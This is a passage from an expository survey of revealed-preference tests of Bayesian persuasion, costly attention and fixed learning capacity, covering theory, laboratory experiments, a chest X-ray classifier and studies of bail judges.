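Computers solve linear programmes quickly, but the analyst first needs the rows, and a region can have a huge number of corners. Suppose a detective can accuse one of 20 suspects, for a payoff of 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong, or accuse nobody, for a payoff of 0.04 in every state. There are 21 states, because the culprit may be someone else. Accusing nobody is optimal when no suspect's probability is above 0.04. At a corner of this region, each suspect's probability is either 0 or 0.04, so the region has 2^20 corners, more than a million.

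Mensch points out that if the number of states is fixed, known algorithms list the corners in polynomial time. Whether any algorithm can do so in general is an open question.

The test can avoid the list, however, by using Farkas' lemma once more. The corners serve only to guarantee that h_i·p ≥ s_a·p wherever action a is optimal for the receiver. Let u(a, ω) be her payoffs. By the lemma, the guarantee holds if and only if there are numbers m_b ≥ 0, one for each other action b on the menu, such that

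h_i(ω) − s(a, ω) ≥ Σ_b m_b [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] for every state ω.

One direction follows from multiplying each line by the probability p(ω) and adding the lines up. If a is optimal at p, every term on the right is nonnegative, so the left side is too. These inequalities are still linear when the m's are unknown, and each action has its own set of them in each menu. For the detective, they take 441 rows and 420 extra unknowns, instead of more than a million corners for a single action.

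In the new certificates, the analyst may replace the observed recommendations with any others that the receiver would obey, instead of moving her beliefs to listed corners. The weights on the new rows give the probability of each recommendation in each state.

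## What the persuasion test can and cannot tell apart

A record that passes Mensch's test is usually consistent with many different senders. An analyst may know more about the sender than the test assumes, or may suspect that the receiver found the information herself.

### A sender who cares only about the action

A sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, such as the prosecutor, has what economists call *transparent motives*. To test for one, Mensch gives the sender a single unknown payoff s(a) for each action, instead of one for each action in each state. With fewer unknowns, less has to cancel in a certificate. A balanced change must still keep each menu Bayes-plausible and put weight on the prior where the sender had informed the receiver. But it no longer has to preserve the probability of each action in each state, only how often she takes the action overall:

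Σ_i x_ia = Σ_i Σ_p y_iap for every action a.

More changes meet this condition, so the test refutes more data. Together with No Improving Action Switches (NIAS), it is again exact.

Suppose the judge learns the whole truth, so she convicts the guilty 30% and acquits everyone else. A sender who shares her aims would choose this, so the data pass the original test. But she would convict just as often if her belief in guilt were 0.5 in 30% of cases, 0 in 20% and her prior of 0.3 in the other 50%. A sender with transparent motives, who cares only about the verdict, gets the same payoff either way. If he gains from informing her at all, he could do better by informing her in the cases where she stays at her prior, so telling her the whole truth is not his best choice. A sender with transparent motives who informs this judge must therefore lead her to exactly the beliefs 0 and 0.5, as the prosecutor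 does.

Mensch's own example has three equally likely states and these payoffs for the receiver:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| *c* | −3 | −3 | 2 |

She takes *b* only if she thinks state 2 has a probability of at least 0.6, and *c* only if she thinks the same of state 3. In the data, she always takes *a* in state 1, *b* in state 2 and *c* in state 3. Let the sender's payoffs from *a*, *b* and *c* be 0, β and γ. He gets (β + γ)/3 on average, and would get 0 by telling her nothing, so β + γ must be positive. But he could instead lead her to the beliefs (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), half the time each, which average to the prior. She would then never take *a*, and he would get (β + γ)/2. Full revelation is therefore never the best choice for a sender of this kind.

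### When only the expected value matters

*Persuasion and Matching* (2025) reports that theorists have made significant progress on the special case in which payoffs are linear in the unknown state, so only the receiver's expected value of the state matters. There is a limit on how far information can spread the receiver's expectations, as in Mensch and Malik's example of an investor facing an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0, 0.5 or 1. A convex curve therefore replaces the hyperplane.

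Piotr Dworczak and Giorgio Martini gave the exact conditions in 2019. Information is optimal for the sender if and only if there is a *price function* Λ, defined on the possible expected values, such that

- Λ is convex, and straight wherever the limit leaves some slack;
- Λ is never below the sender's payoff;
- Λ equals his payoff at every expected value that the information produces.

These conditions are enough because no other information can then give him a higher average payoff. His average payoff from any information is at most the average of Λ over the receiver's expected values. That is at most the average of Λ over the asset's true values, because Λ is convex and the true values are more spread out. For the information he chose, both comparisons are equalities, since Λ bends only where the limit allows no further spreading.

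In the original test, a record that contains the prior alongside other beliefs refutes persuasion immediately, but here a record can contain the prior expected value alongside others without refuting it. Suppose the investor sells if she expects a value below 0.25, buys if she expects more than 0.75, and holds in between. She learns the true value every time, so she sells at 0, holds at 0.5 and buys at 1. Her expected value before any information was also 0.5. If the sender gets 0.25 − z when she sells at an expected value of z, 0 when she holds and z − 0.75 when she buys, full information gives him 1/6 on average and no information gives him 0.

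Mensch therefore counts a change as refuting persuasion only if it puts weight on the prior mean *and* leaves slack in the limit at every value strictly between the lowest and the highest. Any price function would then have to be a straight line, and if a straight line touches the sender's payoff at the prior mean, the sender gains nothing from informing the receiver. The analyst must also exclude changes that would violate the limit where the observed choices already reach it.

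For example, suppose the investor expects 0.1 and sells 20% of the time, and expects 0.6 and holds the other 80%. We can split the expectation of 0.6 into 0.5, with probability 60%, and 0.75, with probability 40%. She is willing to hold at both, and the new expectations stay well inside the limit, so no sender would have chosen her information.

We still need to check only finitely many expected values. For each action, these are the two ends of the range where the action is optimal and any possible true values inside that range. The bends in the price function are nonnegative unknowns in the system, so Farkas' lemma again proves that the test is exact.

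### When the prior changes between menus

Both tests extend to records in which the receiver starts with different priors. Mensch gives each menu its own prior in the balance conditions and keeps the sender's payoffs the same throughout. Variation in the prior can expose contradictions. Suppose the judge gets the prosecutor's usual reports about defendants who are guilty with probability 0.3, but learns the whole truth about defendants who are guilty with probability 0.6. Each group passes on its own, but no single sender fits both. As we saw, the verdicts in the first group rule out a sender who dislikes convicting the innocent. In the second group, the judge would have convicted everyone without information, so the truth only saves the innocent, and the sender must dislike convicting them.

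When the posterior-separable costs of the earlier tests are the same for every prior, the chooser can optimally keep the same posteriors as her prior moves between them. Persuasion has this property only in part, because the sender may no longer have a reason to inform the receiver. Suppose the receiver takes *a* when the probability of state 2 is below 1/3, *c* when it is above 2/3 and *b* in between, and the sender gets 1 from *a* or *c* and 0 from *b*. If the prior probability of state 2 is 0.5, he gains by revealing the state. If it is 0.2, revealing the state is still optimal, but so is giving no information, because she would take *a* anyway.

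### Persuasion or costly attention

A receiver who seems well informed may have looked for the information herself rather than received it from a sender. The theories of costly attention and persuasion both imply NIAS, but neither theory implies the other.

In Mensch's first example, the receiver takes *b* at the belief 0.4 and *c* at 0.8, with a prior of 0.5. No sender would have chosen her information, but a cost of attention can explain it. Suppose learning has no cost while her belief stays between 0.4 and 0.8, and the cost rises steeply outside that range. She then does best to learn until her belief reaches 0.4 or 0.8, which gives her an average payoff of 0.675, compared with 0.65 without information.

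The two theories differ here because a sender's payoff is linear in the receiver's belief as long as the receiver takes the same action, whereas a cost of attention can bend at 0.4, making that belief better for the receiver than any mixture of neighbouring beliefs. With only one menu, some cost of attention explains any choices that satisfy NIAS, because there is no second menu whose information the receiver could have used instead. Choices from one menu can therefore refute persuasion, but they can't show that persuasion explains them better than attention does.

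For example, the judge's 60% conviction rate is consistent with persuasion by a prosecutor, but also with the judge investigating for herself. The reports make her right 70% of the time, and she would be right just as often if she acquitted everybody, so she would have investigated for herself only if it cost her nothing. An analyst who thinks that attention always costs something has a reason to suspect a prosecutor.

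Another of Mensch's examples fits a sender but no cost of attention. The prior probability of state 2 is 0.3, and the payoffs in the two states are:

| Action | Menu | Receiver: state 1, state 2 | Sender: state 1, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | 0.1, −0.23 | 1, −1 |
| a2 | A | −0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| a3 | B | 0.3, −0.7 | 0, 1 |
| a4 | B | −0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| a5 | A and B | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

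In menu A she learns the state, taking a1 in state 1 and a2 in state 2. In menu B she learns nothing and always takes a3. Her gross payoff is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19 in menu A and 0 in menu B. If she instead learned the state only in menu B, she would get 0 in menu A and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.33 in menu B. So she learned the state in the menu where learning it was worth less to her. This violates No Improving Attention Cycles, so no attention cost can explain her choices. Persuasion by the sender in the last column explains them, because revealing the state raises his payoff from 0.4 to 0.7 in menu A but would lower it from 0.3 to 0 in menu B.

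Jakobsen gives a more general reason why attention can't reproduce persuasion across all menus. If better information costs more and the cost doesn't depend on the menu, the receiver won't choose to learn the state when the stakes are small enough. A sender whose interests agree with hers would still reveal it. An experimenter could separate the theories by shrinking the stakes and checking whether the receiver stays informed. Jakobsen also notes that random utility models can't explain persuasion, because the sender changes the receiver's beliefs from one menu to the next.

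### What complete data reveal

Jakobsen's two papers use different kinds of rich data to recover the preferences that Mensch's test leaves undetermined. *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion* (2021) uses the sender's ranking of all information structures for every menu, together with the receiver's choices after each signal. The later *Revealed Persuasion* shows that either the receiver's ranking of menus or her choice frequencies alone are enough to identify the prior and both parties' utilities.

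The method uses menus of two bets. One bet pays prize x if an event occurs and prize y otherwise, and the other pays the reverse. Suppose the receiver prefers x. If the sender does too, he tells her whether the event occurred, and she always gets x. If he prefers y, he tells her nothing, and she has to guess. So if she values the menu as highly as x itself, the analyst knows that the sender also prefers x. By varying the prizes, which can themselves be lotteries, the analyst works out the sender's preferences.

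Identifying the prior requires a different kind of menu, with one safe option and one risky option. The analyst can design it so that if the receiver's prior is below some threshold, the sender tells her nothing and she always takes the safe option. Above the threshold, he informs her and she sometimes takes the risky one. The analyst can then find the prior by moving the threshold until her behaviour changes. If the sender's and receiver's interests coincide perfectly, the sender always reveals everything, and choice data conditional on the state can't identify the prior.

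These sharper results depend on the data and on Jakobsen's assumption that both parties care only about the prize, so an analyst who doubts that assumption can't use them. Mensch allows the sender any payoff from each action in each state.

Complete data also show how persuasion affects the receiver's welfare. Jakobsen proves that she never loses from having more options if and only if the sender's interests coincide with hers or are exactly opposed to them. Otherwise, adding an option to some menu makes the sender choose information that leaves her worse off. The same condition determines whether free public information can hurt her, by leading the sender to tell her less. *Revealed Persuasion* gives six axioms that characterise the receiver's ranking of menus when the analyst knows the prior, and adapts them to choices observed in each state. It leaves open which axioms characterise overall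 choice frequencies.

### An unknown receiver

All of Mensch's tests assume that the analyst knows the receiver's payoffs. He leaves open how to test persuasion when the analyst knows the sender's payoffs instead. The corners at which to check the sender's choice depend on the receiver's payoffs, so the analyst can't list them in advance. The version of the test without corners doesn't help either, because it multiplies the receiver's payoff differences u(a, ω) − u(b, ω) by the unknown numbers m_b, and the system is no longer linear when both are unknown. The same problem arises when an investor's probabilities and utilities are both unknown.

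### Persuasion in the laboratory

In the laboratory experiments that Mensch reviews, the experimenter sets the sender's payoffs, so the experiments test whether senders choose the information that the theory predicts. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, designed their experiment around commitment. As their 2019 working paper describes, an urn holds two blue balls and one red one, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. This is the prosecutor-judge example with a prior of 1/3 that the defendant is guilty.

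The sender first announces a rule for sending messages, which the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour and may secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the revised one. In half of the treatments the sender may send any message, while in the other half he may only report the true colour or send a neutral message. Each of the six treatments had four sessions. In all, 384 students took part, each playing 25 rounds with changing partners.

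Fréchette and colleagues measure how informative a sender is by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess that a receiver who applied Bayes' rule would make. The theory predicts these values:

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Sender may lie | Sender may not lie |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Commitment should therefore make senders more informative if they can lie and less informative if they can't, and in the last ten rounds it did. Senders who could lie also used the two stages differently from those who couldn't, as predicted. In the 80% treatments, senders who could lie announced rules with a correlation of 0.43, and their revisions cut it to 0.02. Those who couldn't lie announced rules with a correlation of 0.83, and their revisions raised it to 0.99.

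The main departure came with full commitment, where the two columns should agree but senders who couldn't lie revealed more than those who could. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders behave as though their announcement didn't bind them. These senders reveal everything if they can't lie. If they can lie, they always say "red", which tells the receiver nothing.

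An analyst who doesn't know a sender's payoffs can't use the test to distinguish a mistake from a different aim. When a sender mistakenly reveals everything, the receiver's guesses pass Mensch's general test, because a sender who wanted her to guess correctly would also reveal everything. Her guesses fail the test for transparent motives, even though the sender is paid only for red guesses. When a sender mistakenly reveals nothing, she always guesses blue, and her guesses are consistent with a sender who wants her to guess blue.

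The test is also too strict for pooled laboratory data. If receivers react to messages at all, a single blue guess when the ball is red is enough to reject persuasion, as a few acquittals of guilty defendants were in the judge example. Mensch mentions that experimenters handle similar noise in tests of attention by adding random errors to the choice probabilities.

Choices alone also can't show that a sender committed to an experiment, since the outcome can be the same without commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender can repeat an experiment and disclose only one result, which he chooses, and the receiver takes this selection into account. The sender may run a very different experiment from the one he would have committed to, but an analyst who sees only states and actions can't observe which experiment he ran.

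### Field data

The test needs data that are rarely available together outside the laboratory: the true state, the prior, and many decisions from the same menu by people who share the same known preferences. If the analyst knows only how often people took each action, the methods described earlier can test whether people used their information well, but nobody has found a corresponding test for how a sender chose that information.

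Empirical researchers have therefore assumed more about the people involved. *Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (Vatter, 2025) studies the quality scores that the US government gives to Medicare Advantage plans, private health insurance for people in the public Medicare programme. The regulator is the sender and the people choosing a plan are the receivers. Mensch points out that the study assumes a functional form for the regulator's problem and estimates its parameters. It also considers only scores that divide quality into ranges, whereas the sender in the persuasion model can choose any way of revealing information.

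These assumptions let the study estimate what a different score would achieve, which no test of consistency can do. Vatter finds that a simple redesign would raise total welfare by the equivalent of 3.7 monthly premiums, and that a certificate with only two grades would achieve 98% of that. More than half of the gain comes from insurers improving their plans to reach the threshold, not from better-informed customers. Mensch's model leaves out this effect because it takes the prior over states as given, whereas in Vatter's setting the sender's choice of information changes the quality of the plans.

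Mensch suggests that news websites might supply the data for his test. An editor with a political slant decides which stories to run, where to put them and how to word the headlines, and the site records which readers click on which links. The researcher would still have to assume that readers have similar preferences and priors, or follow the same readers for long enough to treat each one separately.

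## What the tests have found in data, 1973 to 2026

An exact test of utility maximisation gives only a pass or a fail, so a researcher with real data needs two more numbers. One is the size of the violation, because a shopper who wasted a penny fails the test just as one who wasted half her income does. The other is the *power* of the test, the chance that a person who doesn't follow the theory would fail it. Power matters because someone who had no opportunity to choose badly will always pass.

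### The size of a violation

In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring a violation by how far we have to shrink the shopper's budgets to remove it. In the record that failed his test, she bought (4, 1) at prices 2 and 1, and (1, 4) at prices 1 and 2. Each day she spent 9 and could have bought the other bundle for 6. If we cut each day's budget to two thirds, or 6, the other bundle is no longer strictly cheaper than her budget and the contradiction disappears. Afriat's index is therefore 2/3 for this record, and it is 1 for a record that passes.

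Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum suggested a different measure in 2011, the *money pump*. If the two days kept alternating, a trader could buy (1, 4) for 6 on the day she wants (4, 1), and sell it to her for 9 the next day, when she wants it. He could do the same with (4, 1). Over each pair of days he would make 6, a third of the 18 she spends.

The two measures differ more when one mistake is bigger than the other, because Afriat's index depends on the smallest mistake in the cycle, while the money pump adds the mistakes up. Suppose the second day's prices were 1 and 1.25. She then spent 6 on (1, 4) and could have had (4, 1) for 5.25. Shrinking the budgets by just over an eighth now breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index rises to 0.875, although the first day's mistake is as large as before. The trader would still make 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 out of the 15 she spends, or 25%.

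*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to state-dependent choice data. In the example with menus A and B, the chooser earned 10 on average in menu A. She would have earned 11.25 there with the information she used in menu B, and 15 if she had always known the state. The *improvability difference index* is the largest gain in any menu from using another menu's information, as a share of what full knowledge would earn in that menu. Here it is 1.25/15, or 8.3%. The *improvability efficiency index* is the lowest ratio of what she earned in a menu to what she could have earned there with another menu's information. Here it is 10/11.25, or 0.89. Both indices depend only on the worst comparison in the record, so one bad menu out of twenty can give the same values as twenty equally bad ones.

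### The power of a test

In 1987 Stephen Bronars suggested comparing real shoppers with imaginary ones who spend the same budgets at random. If nearly all the random shoppers pass the test, the real shoppers' success is little evidence that they maximise utility.

The household in the earlier example has 9 to spend in each of two years, at prices (2, 1) and then (1, 2). It violates GARP only if it buys more than 3 loaves in the first year and more than 3 cheeses in the second. A random shopper, equally likely to choose any point on each year's budget line, does each of these a third of the time, so she fails a ninth of the time. A pass rate of 89% among real households would therefore match random choice. If the household had 20 to spend in the second year, it could afford everything that was affordable in the first, and no choice could fail. The British survey data that Kitamura and Stoye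 tested had a milder form of this problem.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing budgets that cross, or menus for which different information is useful. Most of the evidence on attention therefore comes from the laboratory.

### Red balls and blue balls

Caplin and Dean showed New York University students a screen with 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. The students knew the probability of each possible number of red balls in advance. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. Each student faced four menus of actions, 50 times each, and received $10 plus their payoff from one question drawn at random.

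In the first experiment, the screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and a correct answer was worth $2, $10, $20 or $30, depending on the menu. Under No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC), accuracy must not fall as the prize rises. Across all 46 students, it rose from 62% at the lowest prize to 77% at the highest. That result also counts against *signal detection theory*, a standard model in psychology in which people receive a noisy signal of fixed quality, because accuracy would then not improve with the prize.

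Tested individually, 83% of the students showed no significant violation of NIAC, and only one significantly violated No Improving Action Switches (NIAS), which requires each action to be optimal given what the chooser seems to have known. An exact test of NIAC would be quite demanding, because a student's four accuracy rates would come out in the right order only one time in 24 if they had nothing to do with the prizes. But Caplin and Dean count only significant violations. A student who is right 70% of the time over 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a real fall of ten points between two prizes would often go unnoticed. Their comparison with random choice is more reassuring. They calculated how much money each student lost through violations, and these losses were clearly smaller than those of simulated students who chose at random.

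The second experiment tested whether adding an action can make an existing one more popular, which random utility models can't explain. The states were again 49 or 51 red balls. Action *a* always paid 23, and *b* paid 21 in state 1 and 25 in state 2. With only these two actions, students have little reason to look carefully, since a mistake lowers their payoff by only 2. Caplin and Dean then added an action *c* that paid a lot in state 1 and little in state 2. This makes it worth finding out the state, and students who find out that it is state 2 should choose *b*, so *b* may become more popular.

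| What *c* paid (state 1, state 2) | Chose *b* in state 1 | Chose *b* in state 2 | Revealed probability of state 1 given *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 17% | 23% | 43% |
| 30, 10 | 15% | 31% | 32% |
| 35, 5 | 12% | 33% | 27% |
| 40, 0 | 13% | 39% | 25% |

In a random utility model, adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Here, adding *c* increased the choice of *b* in state 2 by an average of 12 percentage points, and 51% of the students showed a significant increase. This may be because the students chose *b* with much better information when *c* was on the menu, as the last column shows. NIAS requires the probability in that column to be at most 50%, and it always was. On this harder set of menus, 65% of the students had no significant violation of NIAC.

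The first two experiments varied how valuable attention was, and the third, with 24 students, varied which states were most valuable to tell apart. The screen had 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. It paid more to distinguish 29 from 31 in one menu and 69 from 71 in another. Across these two menus, the students were right 72.8% of the time in the pair of states where a correct answer paid 10 and 64.9% in the pair where it paid 1. NIAC gives six such inequalities for the experiment's four menus. All six held in the pooled data, three of them by a significant margin.

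These passes depend on the experimenters having set the states, announced the prior, and treated 50 screens with different arrangements of balls as 50 repetitions of the same decision. The passes show that *some* cost of attention fits the pooled choices, but not what form that cost takes.

### What attention costs look like

Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, used similar tasks to narrow down the cost of information. Their main change, as their 2018 working paper explains, was to pay in *probability points* in the experiments where this mattered. A student who earned 40 points had a 40% chance of a fixed cash prize. If she maximises expected utility, 40 points are worth eight times as much to her as 5 points, whatever her attitude to risk, whereas with cash payments the analyst would have to guess the ratio.

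The first experiment repeated the test of spillovers with 28 students. When the third option was added, students chose *b* 56% of the time in the state where it was best, up from 28%. In the next experiment, 52 students chose between two actions with 49 or 51 red balls on the screen, for 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Accuracy rose from 67% to 75% as the reward increased. Of these students, 81% had no significant violation of NIAS or NIAC, 17% violated only NIAC and 2% violated only NIAS.

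For the pooled data, Dean and Neligh looked for evidence that the condition holds, so a small sample would have made the theory less likely to pass. They had much less data on each individual, so there they counted only significant failures against the theory. The 81% is therefore closer to an upper estimate of the share of students who fit the theory than to the share shown to fit it.

The students' choices did not fit the most popular cost function, in which attention costs κ times the expected fall in entropy. Under that function, the odds of being right in this experiment are e^(s/κ), where s is the number of points at stake. At 5 points the odds were 67 to 33, which implies a κ of about 7. With that κ, the odds at 95 points should have been more than 600,000 to 1. They were 3 to 1, which implies a κ of about 86. Students did respond to the prize, but far less than the entropy cost predicts.

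Pooling could exaggerate this, because the average of many people with different κ's needn't behave like any one of them. So Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of prizes for each student. Accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 of the 221 comparisons and too fast in 8.

A third experiment, with 54 students, varied the prior probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.85 and kept the payoffs the same. Raising the prior makes NIAS harder to satisfy. With a prior of 0.85, a student who chooses *a* 51% of the time in state 2 must choose it at least 91% of the time in state 1, because otherwise she would do better on average by always choosing *a*. The pooled figure was 91%, right at the limit. At that prior 11% of the students violated NIAS significantly, compared with at most 2% at the other priors. The experiment therefore gave little sign that most students ignored base rates.

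The same data also test Locally Invariant Posteriors, the prediction that a person keeps the same posteriors when her prior changes but stays between them. The prediction did moderately well. Average posteriors changed significantly in only one of six comparisons. When the prior moved outside the range of a student's earlier posteriors, however, she should have stopped learning and always chosen *a*, but only about 30% of such students did. Because the payoffs never changed, these results could not refute the whole class of uniformly posterior-separable costs, as we saw, but they do count against costs such as entropy that leave no ties.

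The fourth experiment gives the strongest evidence against the entropy cost. The number of red balls took one of 8 to 20 values on either side of 50. One action paid $10 if the number was below the dividing line, and the other paid $10 if it was above. Under the entropy cost, as under any of the invariant costs described earlier, a student should be right equally often in all states on the same side of the line, because those states have the same payoffs. The 23 students were right more often when the number was further from 50. This is unsurprising, since 41 red balls are easier to tell from 59 than 50 are from 51.

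Dean and Neligh conclude that their data best fit a generalised cost function that lets accuracy respond more flexibly to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

### Is the capacity to learn fixed?

The experiments so far compared costs of attention. An older idea in Sims's work and in psychology is that people have a fixed capacity for attention, which they can direct at different things but can't expand. Caplin and colleagues first circulated an exact test of this idea in January 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

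Suppose someone has a fixed set of information structures, all free, and picks the best one for each menu. Whatever she used in menu j was then also available in menu i. So for every pair of menus,

G(A_i, π_i) ≥ G(A_i, π_j),

where G is the gross payoff and π_i the revealed information structure, as in NIAC. Caplin and colleagues call this condition, including the case i = j, which is NIAS, *No Improving Switches* (NIS). It is necessary for the same reason as NIAC, since the revealed structures can stand in for her true information. It is sufficient because we can take the set of available structures to be exactly the ones she revealed.

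When capacity is fixed, there are no unknown costs to cancel, so a single improving switch is enough to show a violation, even if switches in other menus would bring losses.

Dean and Neligh's experiment with four prizes gives a worked example. Here is how often the students chose each action in each state for the two lowest prizes, as shares of all choices:

| | Prize 5: state 1 | Prize 5: state 2 | Prize 40: state 1 | Prize 40: state 2 |
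|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Action 2 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Action 1 is right in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. At a prize of 5, the students' choices were worth (0.37 + 0.30) × 5 = 3.35, or 3.34 before the rounding in the table. If they had learned as much as they did at a prize of 40, they would have earned (0.38 + 0.33) × 5 = 3.55. They evidently could have learned more at the low prize and didn't, so NIS fails. With the learning they showed at the low prize, their earnings at the prize of 40 would have fallen from 28.4 to 26.8. This loss of 1.6 is larger than the gain of 0.21 at the low prize, so NIAC holds and a cost of attention can explain both choices.

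In experiments like this one, NIS requires accuracy to be *exactly* the same at every prize. Real data will never meet such a condition, so the size of the violation and its statistical significance matter more than the bare verdict. Caplin and colleagues calculated both for three sets of published experiments:

| Task | Difference index | Efficiency index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more red or blue balls? | 8.6% | 0.89 | below 0.01 |
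| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 1.6% | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Are there more heptagons or nonagons? | 7% | 0.91 | below 0.01 |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 24% | 0.67 | below 0.01 |
| How wide is the angle, from 35 to 55 degrees? | 2% | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The fixed-capacity theory fails for colours, shapes and counting. In all three, almost all the failures came from participants doing better when the prize was higher. Since the same people faced the different prizes, pooled accuracy can rise only if some of them learned more, but the pooled data don't show how many did.

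The shapes task, which Caplin ran with Dániel Csaba, John Leahy and Oded Nov in 2020, also shows how strict exact conditions are. Accuracy rose from 63% when a correct answer earned one point to 69% when it earned 16, then fell to 68% at 32. That drop is enough to violate NIAC, though it could easily be due to chance.

For equations, the students were already right more than 80% of the time at the lower prize, so they had little room to improve, and the experiment had only two prizes. In 2020, Ambuj Dewan and Neligh gave the same 81 people both the dots task and the angles task, with the same range of rewards and 8,100 answers for each task. Larger rewards clearly improved accuracy with the dots but hardly changed it with the angles. Caplin and colleagues suggest that you can always count dots again, but looking longer at an angle doesn't tell you whether it is 40 or 45 degrees. People may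 have a fixed capacity for such tasks, or they may be able to judge angles better but not find these rewards worth the effort. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because accuracy doesn't change in either case.

### A classifier for chest X-rays

Analysts have to work out or control what human subjects want, but they can write down a machine-learning algorithm's payoff, because training adjusts the algorithm to make a chosen *loss function* small. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, used this to test an algorithm in the same way as the students. They trained CheXNeXt, a neural network that scores each chest X-ray between 0 and 1 for pneumonia, on 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3% had the label "pneumonia".

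The loss for a score a is −β log a if the patient has pneumonia and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) if not. The weight β determines how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. Caplin and colleagues trained the network about 400 times at each of three weights, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and averaged the scores to remove most of the randomness of training. Varying β serves the same purpose as varying the prize in the experiments with balls.

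NIAS is easy to check here. If the probability of pneumonia is γ, the score with the lowest expected loss satisfies

a/(1 − a) = βγ/((1 − β)(1 − γ)).

With β = 0.99, an X-ray with the average risk of 1.27% should get a score of 0.56. The network's scores followed this formula closely for every weight, so it passes NIAS. A doctor who read 0.56 as a 56% chance of pneumonia would greatly overestimate the risk.

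To compare what the network learned under the three weights, Caplin and colleagues adjusted its scores by this formula to suit each loss function, and then calculated the average loss, given here in hundredths:

| Weight used to calculate the loss | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

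NIS requires the smallest loss in each row to be the one for the network trained with that row's weight. This is true only of the first row. Whichever loss we want to minimise, training with a weight of 0.7 and adjusting the scores afterwards works best. Caplin and colleagues reject the fixed-capacity theory with a p-value of 0.001. This is surprising because the obvious way to describe training is as picking the best of a fixed set of possible networks.

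NIAC holds. For example, the first and last networks have a combined loss of 3.750 + 1.370 = 5.120 on their own loss functions, and swapping them would raise it to 3.762 + 1.365 = 5.127. The choices therefore fit a cost of learning. Under this cost, what the network learned with weight 0.7 costs 0.00007 to 0.00012 more, in units of loss, than what it learned with weight 0.99.

Caplin and colleagues point out that the test had power, because any other assignment of the three networks to the three loss functions would have failed. But the differences are tiny, and when they resampled the X-rays, the condition held exactly in only 53% of the samples. The pass shows only that the data don't reject a cost of learning, which is weaker than establishing one.

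The analysis also assumes that the labels are correct. The cost needn't correspond to computing time or electricity. Caplin and colleagues call it a *pseudo-cost* and compare it to implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to behave as if the loss function contained an extra penalty.

### Judges and bail

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't set the state and can't observe all of it. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial must predict whether he will miss his court date or commit another crime. If she jails him, nobody learns what he would have done. The analyst also can't assume that the defendants she jailed would have behaved like those she released. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, explains that the two groups aren't random samples of the same population if judges also act on things that aren't in the records.

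The review describes a 2018 study that used two features of the American system to get around this problem. The law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which limits what their payoffs can depend on. The courts also assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the lenient judges' releases provide some evidence about the people the strict judges jailed.

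Ashesh Rambachan built a test of the NIAS type on this kind of data and in 2024 applied it to judges in New York City. An invented example shows how it can work. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of the defendants who have never missed a court date, and 15% of those released get into trouble, or 9% of the whole group. A lenient colleague who sees the same kind of defendants releases 90%, and 20% of those get into trouble, or 18% of the group. Even if the 10% he jailed would all have got into trouble, the total can't exceed 28%. So of the 40% whom the strict judge jailed, at most (28 − 9)/40 = 47.5% would have got into trouble.

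Suppose that among the defendants who *have* missed a court date, half of those the judge releases get into trouble. If she cares only about the risk, she releases people below some threshold t and jails people above it. The first group implies that t is at most 47.5%, and the second that it is at least 50%. Adding the two inequalities cancels t and gives 50% ≤ 47.5%, a contradiction. The perturbation is simple enough to explain in court. She could have jailed a few more people from the second group and released as many from the first, and fewer would have got into trouble.

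Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The method has to assume that a past missed court date matters to the judge only as a sign of risk. If she sympathises with one group for some other reason, she may have a different threshold for each group, and the contradiction disappears. The method doesn't have to assume anything about what else she knows, because the averages must respect her threshold even if she has met the defendant or read his file. A judge may pass the test because she predicts well, or because her colleagues are no more lenient than she is, which makes the analyst's limits on what jailed defendants would have done too wide to detect mistakes.

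Court records also have more ordinary faults. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares bail decisions with the judges' written reasons and finds three kinds. Judges knew details of the case that the database didn't contain, they knew about crimes or custody in other places, and some forms were wrong, with boxes ticked for several kinds of bail order at once. A test that allows for private information can handle the first two, provided the judge knew at least what the analyst uses to sort the defendants. The third is a problem because it corrupts the record of what the judge decided.

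### YouTube comments and chess moves

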